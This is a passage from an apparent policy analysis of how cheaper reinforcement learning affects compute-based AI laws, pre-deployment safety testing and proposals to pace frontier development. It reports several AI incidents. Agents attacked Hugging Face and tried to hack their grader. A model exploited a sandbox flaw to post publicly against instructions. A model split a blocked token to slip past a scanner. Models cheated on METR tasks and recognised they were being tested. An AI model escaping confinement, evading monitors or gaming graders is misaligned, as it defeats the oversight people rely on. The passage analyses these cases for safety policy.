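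Lambert's warning is about complete training, so SWE-2's success doesn't contradict it. Cognition improved one skill in a model that Moonshot had already taken through every stage of training. A developer that starts from a purely pretrained model and wants to compete in every subject faces all of these costs. Lambert thinks outsiders could still do this, but only with a lot of funding and commitment.

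The largest companies also have customers, an advantage that cheaper compute does not provide. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, predicts that closed laboratories could pull ahead by running RL directly on user feedback. Cursor already does this with its coding model. A developer that gives its model away usually cannot see how people use it, so it has less feedback to learn from.

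RL savings seem to spread existing abilities quickly while doing little to reduce the leading developers' advantage in new ones. This is roughly what Pilz and colleagues predicted, with open releases making the spread faster than lower training costs alone would.

### How the law counts training compute

Several laws impose extra safety requirements on developers based on training compute. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities.

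California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the National Law Review. The strictest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws.

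#### Reinforcement learning and later changes

California's definition explicitly counts RL. Under the statute, as quoted by the California Department of Technology, the compute total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications".

A saving in RL compute can therefore move a model below the legal threshold. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 5 × 10^25 for RL. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the law covers the model. If a new method halves the RL compute, the developer can make an equally capable model with 8.5 × 10^25 operations, and the law no longer covers it.

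The law is less clear about companies that modify someone else's model. The compute used to train the original may count toward the modified model's total, making it a frontier model. But the law defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. On a plain reading, a start-up that adds 10^24 operations of RL to a downloaded model is therefore not covered, however capable the resulting model is.

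The EU AI Act's threshold is based on the cumulative compute used for training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubted that this would capture reasoning models unless regulators interpreted it quite broadly. That seems too pessimistic for RL before release, because a recital to the Act counts compute used to enhance a model before deployment, including through fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. The objection is stronger for the compute a finished model uses to produce long answers, because that is not training.

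Under a rule of thumb in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the company could add almost 10^25 operations of RL without reaching that threshold. More efficient RL lets it improve the model more with the same compute.

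### How quickly a fixed threshold erodes

A threshold fixed in operations covers less and less capability as training becomes more efficient. At sixfold a year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take:

after one year: 10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25

after two years: 10^26 ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24

A year after a model is trained with compute exactly at California's line, someone could therefore match it with a sixth as much. The compute needed would fall below the EU's line after about 15 months, or after about two years and four months at the older estimate of 2.7-fold a year.

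The sixfold figure may be too high for this purpose, because it includes some gains that come from longer answers rather than from training methods. Those gains still matter to a regulator, because a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations may be as dangerous as an older one trained with 10^26 if its user can pay for longer answers.

The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that growing budgets and better chips could also push more developers over the legal threshold. This can happen even as savings keep other strong models below it. A company that quintuples its compute every year soon crosses 10^26 operations, while another uses far less to match last year's best models.

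### The Claude models below the line

Anthropic made the problem concrete when it disclosed that it had trained most of the year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the statement that many of them used "considerably less" and reports a clarification on social media that the figure includes RL and other training after pretraining.

That makes the total comparable with California's threshold. On compute alone, those Claude models would not be frontier models under SB 53, and deploying them would not trigger its requirement for a transparency report. Anthropic could still be a large frontier developer because of other models. The disclosure does not show that any of those Claude models fall below the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower.

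Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training compute, replied that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, having used more than 10^26 operations. He considers a case in which Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, so a developer would still need about 10^26 operations to match it. In that case, the threshold would still cover the most capable models, but only just. After one more year of savings at the sixfold rate, training a model like Fable 5 would take far fewer operations than the threshold.

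The same thread raised a problem for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because a hidden project would need less compute than the agreements' designers assumed.

### Whether the threshold is still a useful filter

Caputo's wider criticism is that lawmakers based these rules on the belief that better models would come mainly from larger pretraining runs. While that was true, regulators could watch a few companies with huge clusters and roughly predict what each run would produce. If progress comes instead from reasoning, new algorithms or better data, more companies could reach the frontier, and in more ways. The EU can designate a model on other grounds, but Caputo expects regulators to rely mainly on the 10^25 threshold in practice, because they have limited staff and need some way to decide which models to examine.

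Part of this argument is out of date, because Caputo wrote when pretraining seemed to have stalled, and OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026. But efficiency gains at any stage of training still let stronger models fall below a fixed legal threshold.

The case for keeping a compute threshold is that it is easy to apply, since a developer can calculate its planned operations before training starts, whereas a capability test needs a finished model. California has to review its definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. Under the statute, reviewers should prefer tests that are simple, that developers can apply early and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two criteria but is harder for outsiders to verify. Nesov, for example, guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26 operations but has since cut that estimate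 by roughly a factor of four.

A legal threshold used as a first filter can safely catch too many models, because closer evaluation can release the harmless ones. Missing a dangerous model is worse, since nobody may ever evaluate it. Cheaper training leads to more of these misses because capable models can be built below the threshold. The threshold is therefore defensible as a first filter only if lawmakers keep lowering it or add another way to catch capable models beneath it.

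How far to lower the threshold depends on the law's aim. If the aim is to oversee frontier developers, as California's review instructs, the threshold can stay high as long as the leading laboratories keep spending more. If the aim is to oversee everyone who can build a model with a particular dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall about sixfold a year and would soon cover many small developers. The $500 million revenue test exempts small developers from the heaviest duties, which makes sense for the first aim but not for the second.

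Pilz and colleagues favour focusing on the largest developers, which encounter new dangers first, but only "for a time". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats which companies to cover as one of the main decisions California still has to make in carrying out SB 53.

Getting that choice right would not be enough. OpenAI is the kind of company lawmakers had in mind, yet SB 53 did not cover its models' break-in at Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

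### What the lag means for defenders

Once a capable open model is released, its developer cannot take it back or stop people from removing its safeguards. When a dangerous ability first appears in closed models, the lag before open models gain it is therefore roughly the time everyone else has to prepare.

Suppose a laboratory finds that its new model can break into a widely used type of server. The laboratory takes 30 days to confirm this and warn the software's maintainers, who need 90 days to fix the flaws. Hospitals and companies take another 60 days to install the update, for a total of 180 days. If open models lag by six and a half months, as in Epoch AI's cybersecurity estimate, most users would be safe about two weeks before an open model could break into the servers. With the three-month lag on Raschka's general index, an open model could do so while the maintainers were still working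 on the fixes.

Even a finished fix can help attackers until users install it. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page described a test on the Firefox browser, whose developers publish the code for security fixes before the updates reach users. The open model GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Defenders could shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, which would help regardless of how the lag between open and closed models changes.

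Laboratories can also give defenders a head start by letting the maintainers of important software use a closed model before releasing it. A laboratory may have the model privately for weeks or months, and defenders would gain this time in addition to the period Raschka measures, which begins when the model becomes public. Pilz and colleagues want governments to set up ways for large developers to share such information, and to require those developers to assess what would happen if a new ability spread.

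A head start helps less where attack is much easier than defence. For example, Pilz and colleagues say that a very capable protein model may still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. They think governments should prepare early to restrict the spread of such abilities.

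## How much time is left for safety testing

The argument that cheaper training squeezes safety testing has four steps:

1. Developers must test a model for dangerous abilities before people use it.
2. Some of these tests take a fixed time, however quickly the developer trained the model.
3. Faster training brings the next model sooner.
4. Each model therefore gets a smaller part of the testing it needs.

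The last step does not follow from the other three alone. In the earlier example, making RL four times faster cut a 180-day cycle to about 140 days. If the laboratory spent 20 days of the original cycle on testing, it still has those 20 days after RL gets faster. Testing time falls only if the laboratory also cuts it. Cutting it in proportion, to about 15.5 days, would bring the release forward by another four and a half days.

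Outside evaluators have less control over how much time they have for testing. A team that tests one model at a time and needs two weeks for each can test 26 a year. If developers release 40, the team misses 14. METR says it has limited capacity and may skip releases. Its page of task-length results still had no figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3 after the May 2026 update.

### What the tests involve

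Automated benchmarks are the quickest tests. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, received OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The model scored about 61% on difficult virology questions, while human experts scored 21.6%.

A benchmark can't measure further progress once models reach the top of its scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for an earlier model in the series, reports scores of 100% on ExploitBench and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The next model has almost no room to score higher, so evaluators need new questions, which can take much longer to prepare than to run. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test in which the model predicts the outcomes of biology experiments. To make sure the answers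 were not already public, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics.

In expert probing, or red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of a model or break its safeguards. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reports that Anthropic had outsiders red-team Claude Fable 5 for more than 1,000 hours. Twenty-five people working full time can do 1,000 hours of testing in a week, so a developer with enough money and contacts can finish this much quickly.

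Trials with human participants are slower. Researchers give one group the model and another only ordinary resources, then compare how well the groups do at a task related to building a weapon. If the laboratory work takes eight weeks, recruiting more participants makes the result more precise but doesn't shorten the trial. The answer may also remain unclear. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

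To test a model on long agent tasks, METR gives it each task six times, for about 1,000 runs. The whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, although the runs could in theory finish in a day, because the software breaks, some tasks need repair, and people have to check the runs in which the model may have cheated. Preparing new tasks takes longer still, since skilled people usually have to complete them first to establish how hard they are. Having three people attempt each of twenty new 80-hour tasks would take 4,800 hours, or more than two years of one person's work.

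### How much time evaluators have had

In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the tests had also become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for newer models, and that one current tester called the change "reckless". These accounts all rely on the same *Financial Times* report, so they count as one piece of evidence.

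When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous abilities OpenAI tests for. That policy does not show how many days the testers had.

Firmer figures come from evaluators' reports and from system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's tests. miclchen collected many of these figures, with help from an AI model, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The table combines them with SecureBio's dates for GPT-6.2 Astra. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.

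| Model | Release | Evaluator | Stated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
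| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | 19 days to the final report |

These testing periods are far shorter than the six months for GPT-4, but they have not steadily shortened since early 2025. SecureBio had more than twice as long to test GPT-6.2 Astra as GPT-5.5, although RL had presumably become cheaper in between. The sample is small, and many developers don't publish testing times.

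Most of the testing periods are shorter than 20 business days, the minimum that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes as appropriate for most serious risks. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release, which roughly meets that standard. SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for 19 days, 15 of which were weekdays.

The clearest case of lost test coverage is Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, received a first version on January 24, 2026 and a second on January 26. Anthropic released the model on February 5. According to the system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

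The time an evaluator gets depends on the developer's permission as well as its schedule, and sometimes an evaluator gets none. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. METR had access to Anthropic that autumn, so the company had not shut out every outsider.

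### When extra days do not settle the question

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. One reason is cheating. In METR's June evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

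METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon at 50% success in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. Another week of the same runs would have helped little, because the tasks had too many loopholes and too few were long enough.

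Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, and a longer test doesn't fix this if they still recognize it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of automated audit transcripts, researchers' readings of the model's internal activity suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36% for three recent predecessors. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behavior.

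#### OpenAI's long-running model

Short tests can also miss problems that appear only during long use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work for very long periods. When OpenAI let some of its staff use the model under monitoring, the model did things that the usual tests had not revealed.

In one case, researchers told a model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The model was working on a public benchmark whose instructions were to submit results to GitHub, a website for sharing code. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in the software that confined it, found one, and posted its work publicly. Earlier models had given up when they reached the same barrier.

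In another case, a scanner detected a password-like token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program was running. Each step could look harmless to a monitor that checked one action at a time.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long attempts and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior and missed only cases that OpenAI judged low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access. It concluded that tests before deployment must be combined with limited, monitored use and the ability to pause.

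### Training cost or competition

Cheaper training does not by itself give a laboratory a reason to test less. If nobody else were building similar models, a laboratory that saved 40 days on RL could use them all for testing and still release on the original date. The 2025 press accounts blame competition for rushed testing. City AM names Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals OpenAI was racing, and TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) also cites open models from companies such as DeepSeek.

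DeepSeek's role suggests that the two explanations, competition and cheaper RL, overlap. DeepSeek became a competitor partly because it could train a strong reasoning model cheaply. Lower costs can therefore reduce a laboratory's testing time by helping its rivals, even if the laboratory's own training runs take as long as before. Competition seems to be the more direct cause, with cheaper RL one of several things that intensify it.

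Competition does not always stop a company from taking more time to test. In the newsletter thezvi, Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who welcomed the company's decision to withdraw its popular long-running model for more testing, even though this slowed its own research. Mowshowitz thought it was a bad sign that such a decision counted as good news.

### Ways to fit in more testing

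#### Testing before training ends

A laboratory can give evaluators a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training) so they can start testing while RL continues. This works well for finding out what a model knows, but safeguards can change late in the process. The first variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested, with its outer filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests on a test about evading DNA-order screening. A week after hearing of the problem, OpenAI supplied a corrected variant that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. Evaluators had to test the model again to confirm that the fix worked.

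Faster RL also leaves less time for this overlap. A 54-day RL stage is long enough for three two-week METR evaluations in a row, while a 13.5-day stage would be about as long as one.

#### Automating the tests

For now, automation saves more time on running and checking tests than on designing them, because designing good tests is harder to automate. AI can already search thousands of runs for signs of cheating, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a simulation, based on the company's internal coding traffic, that tries to forecast misbehavior. But in METR's November study, AI designed useless tests, and Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

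#### Working inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a laboratory and can study models between releases. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a red-teamer who spent three weeks at Anthropic imagining being an evil Claude and looking for ways to start a hidden AI deployment. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR also gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report.

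Deep access to a developer's internal systems lets evaluators investigate questions they can't answer with a short test of a finished model. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behavior was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had caught and reported it. If a later model misbehaves less, training may have made it safer or taught it to avoid detection. METR says evaluators would need deep access to tell which had happened.

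The companies still control the terms of these evaluations. Any of them could have withdrawn partway through METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and they could redact non-public information about themselves. Anthropic had a similar right to redact METR's November assessment and used it heavily. Embedded evaluators may learn more than outsiders, but the public has to take more of their findings on trust.

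#### Using cheap RL for safety

Cheaper RL also makes it easier to turn an incident into training tasks and retrain a faulty model. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

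Mowshowitz argues that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". Each round of training removes the failures the developer can see. If it also teaches the model to hide similar failures, test scores improve while the danger remains. The developer can guard against this by keeping some incidents out of training and using them only for testing. Retraining costs little, but the developer needs enough separate incidents to train on some and reserve others for testing.

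### Tests that cannot be hurried

More chips speed up benchmarks and more people speed up expert probing, but long runs by a single agent are harder to shorten. Suppose a test takes seven days, and the model spends 80% of that time generating text and the rest waiting for software. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as fast. At that speed, text generation would drop from 5.6 days to about 2.2, but the model would still wait 1.4 days for software, so the test would take about 3.6 days.

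Evaluators need many runs to detect rare failures. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 describes incidents that occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If a failure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in each run, evaluators need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. That is easy with short questions, but if each task takes a day, 1,000 agents working in parallel would need a month.

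Human trials and monitored use are the hardest safety tests to shorten, because both depend on how people behave over time. Training the model faster doesn't speed them up. A laboratory can start them early or limit who uses the model until the tests are finished.

### How often to test, and with how much margin

A developer can also plan tests by how much models improve between them. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, its growth over t months is:

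growth between tests = g^(t/12)

Algorithmic efficiency is estimated to improve sixfold a year, which means a factor of √6, or about 2.4, in six months. The table also includes the case where training compute grows fourfold a year, for a combined yearly gain of 24-fold. Ten weeks is the time between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

| Time between tests | Growth from efficiency alone | Growth from efficiency and compute |
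|---|---|---|
| Ten weeks | 1.4-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Three months | 1.6-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Six months | 2.4-fold | 4.9-fold |

When models improve faster, they change more between safety tests held at fixed intervals. If METR's estimate is right that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, tests held every six months would have to be held about every three months to keep the amount of improvement between them the same.

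The developer also needs a safety margin for improvements people make to a model after the test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques such as giving a model a web browser, writing better prompts and choosing the best of several answers. It expresses each technique's benefit as the increase in training compute that would have improved the score equally. For most techniques that increase was more than fivefold, and for some it was more than 20-fold, while any fine-tuning they needed usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

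Multiplying the two factors gives a rough safety margin:

margin = growth between tests × gain from later improvements

With a test every three months and a fivefold gain from later improvements, the margin is about 1.6 × 5 = 8. The test should therefore show that a version of the model with eight times the effective compute would still be safe. With a test every six months, the margin is about 12. These figures probably count some improvements twice, because the sixfold estimate already includes gains such as longer answers.

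The 2023 review came before large-scale RL for reasoning, so it may understate how much a determined developer can add to a model today, as Cognition did with SWE-2. Later training can also cost far more than 1% of what the original training cost, as it reportedly did at Cursor. Cheaper RL lets more people make such additions, which matters most for open models because their developers cannot control what others do with them.

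Evaluators have started to consider this margin. In its GPT-5 report, METR also assessed whether incremental further development could create risks. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic concludes that the model falls short of CB-2, the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". A model that close to the threshold has little margin for later improvements.

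### What triggers a test

Early safety frameworks used growth in effective compute to trigger testing. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for them after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. At 24-fold growth a year, effective compute doubles in 2.6 months, quadruples in 5.2 and grows sixfold in 6.8. The time limits in Anthropic's and Google's rules would trigger tests for a model that improved through better RL without a new pretraining run, if the companies kept track of the time.

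By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic organized their published tests mainly around levels of ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups tests by whether they measure "High" or "Critical" ability in biology, hacking and AI self-improvement. Anthropic uses the label CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind, and put more weight on regular risk reports and outside review.

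Ability levels work better than compute limits as training gets cheaper, because they do not depend on how much compute a developer used. But finding out whether a model has reached a level requires testing, so the company still needs a rule for when to test. A model that reaches a level may also still be released. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for hacking and "High" in the other two areas, and launched it with safeguards.

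A rule that ties tests to public release would come too late for some risks. METR's Frontier Risk Report concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. OpenAI's early checks on GPT-6 Astra led to the August restrictions almost four weeks before the model's release. Cheaper RL makes early checks more important, because a laboratory can substantially improve a model and use it internally between public releases.

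## Proposals to slow progress, and whether they would shift effort to reinforcement learning

Rules about when to test a model let companies decide how fast to develop it. In the autumn of 2026, leading figures at Anthropic and OpenAI proposed what they call pacing, which means limiting the speed of frontier development so that safety work can keep up. If a limit covers only pretraining, a laboratory can keep improving its models through RL, which gets cheaper with each new saving.

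### The case for pacing

In September, Anthropic's chief executive gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. The second is the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software that graded their work. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with the same faults could take over computers across the whole internet.

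Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. The models of the time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers would have had nothing useful to study. Today's models give them plenty to study, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. His version of pacing would let companies continue training, but they would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

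Anthropic committed on its own to the first part of his plan, giving those evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The rest would require companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes agreement difficult. It would also require those countries' governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian states.

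Amodei (2026) followed in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation including risk assessments, audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Anthropic adopted a version of the speed limit at once. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, and that the wait may grow. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed its next model by six weeks, to January, and moved more than 100 staff to safety work.

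### A limit based on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed tracking pretraining loss, which is easier to measure. He argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better pretraining, so developers could use the loss as a warning that more are on the way. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

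Models may reach that range soon. OpenAI's model with a loss of about 0.76 has already produced important mathematical results. At the 2026 improvement rate of 0.156 a year, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months. At the 2022 to 2025 rate, it would have taken almost three years.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Developers would then set the next limit and milestone. Because these limits have no end date, a laboratory that wants to cross one has a reason to invest in the safety research.

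He did not propose relying on loss alone. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that he named progress outside pretraining as one of the proposal's weaknesses, along with the difficulty of comparing companies. But much of the debate since then has been about the simple version, in which developers agree not to train any model below a certain loss.

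Choosing a loss limit would involve guesswork. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit of 0.70 could take effect too late or hold back models that pose no new danger.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks.

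The first problem is that a limit on loss doesn't account for what RL adds. Suppose a limit in early 2025 had banned models with a loss below 0.89. It would have banned GPT-4.5, with a loss of 0.876, and allowed o3, with a loss of 0.902, although o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's capability index and GPT-4.5 scored 137. Any limit between the two losses would have had the same result.

The example is a weaker objection to a limit on loss if the aim is to restrict what a model could become. OpenAI gained 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 would have scored 159 if the same later training had added 22 points to it. We can't know whether the full gain would have carried over, but a limit on loss does restrict the starting point for later training.

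Kaplan also warns that developers could change the training method to raise the measured loss without weakening the model. This would let them avoid the limit with almost no downside, according to the summary of his argument in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

The arithmetic of loss shows how little it takes. Suppose a model's loss is 0.80 on a test text of 1,000 tokens, and its developer trains it to give a probability of only 0.0001 to ten of the correct tokens. Each of those tokens now has a loss of −ln(0.0001), or 9.2:

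new loss = (990 × 0.80 + 10 × 9.2) ÷ 1,000 = 0.88

Spoiling 1% of a model's predictions undoes about half a year of improvement at OpenAI's recent pace. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss is infinite if the test text contains a Z, but it could still be extremely capable.

An auditor would easily catch that one. To catch subtler tricks, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. Some cases would remain unclear even then, because a company might have good reasons to change its tokenizer or train its models to predict several tokens at once, and either change can alter the loss.

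Comparing losses between companies is probably an easier problem. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Splitting a passage into 30% more tokens would turn a loss of 0.90 into 0.69, inside Pachocki's danger range, even though the model predicted the passage no better. Dividing the total loss by the number of letters instead removes this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared test text.

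Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards RL, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behavior. Lorica notes a related worry in Kaplan's reply, that companies could use the time under the limit to look for better training methods.

### How much effort could move

Moving chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning (RL) would do little to improve models. By SemiAnalysis's estimates, giving all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's pretraining chips to RL and related training would increase the compute for that training by about 13%. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a model's score, a 13% increase would add about half a point.

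Researchers' time could matter more, because people who now look for better pretraining methods could build RL environments or look for savings in RL instead. Faisal reports Kaplan's concern that laboratories would turn to smaller pretrained models with heavier training afterwards. Pretraining research would also keep some of its value under the limit, because it could make those models smaller. If a better method reached the permitted loss with half as many parameters, each token in RL would take half as many operations, and the same budget would cover twice as many rollouts. A limit on loss would therefore give companies a new reason to make RL cheaper.

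In Ivanov's study of open models, about half of the progress came from something other than lower loss. If a limit had frozen loss and nothing else had changed, those models would have kept improving at roughly half their old pace. At OpenAI, loss barely improved from 2023 to 2025, so a limit would have slowed its progress only a little in those years. Loss fell quickly there in 2026, and the same limit would probably have slowed progress a great deal.

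Larsen and colleagues, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, consider how far RL could take existing pretrained models. They find it plausible that further training after pretraining would be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely build still smarter systems despite the limit.

Published experiments give mixed evidence on whether limiting pretraining would also limit RL. Khatri and colleagues found that performance levelled off in every run, and that the choice of starting model had the largest effect on the level it reached. This suggests that a limit on pretraining would eventually hold RL back too. But those runs used a fixed set of mathematics problems, and a frontier laboratory can keep adding harder tasks. Nobody knows whether RL on today's best pretrained models would level off before they could replace human researchers, and the value of a limit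 on loss depends heavily on the answer.

### Whether more RL would make models more dangerous

RL strengthens whatever behavior produced a high score, including cheating that the grader did not detect. This makes Kaplan's concern reasonable, but it needs evidence.

#### Learning to please the grader

A model that satisfies its grader usually satisfies its users too, so it is hard to tell which it is optimizing for. Researchers could test this by taking versions of a model from different stages of a single RL run and teaching each version that its grader prefers one thing and its users prefer another. If a model were taught that graders prefer short answers and users prefer long ones, the length of its answers would show which it was optimizing for. If later versions followed the grader's preference more often, the additional RL would be the likely cause, because all the versions would share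 the same pretraining.

Cursor's coding model learned to issue broken commands to avoid a bad score, which shows that RL can teach a model to pursue reward instead of helping its users. This becomes dangerous when a capable model can get a better score by deceiving people or attacking the grading software, as OpenAI's agents tried to do in July.

#### How a habit might spread

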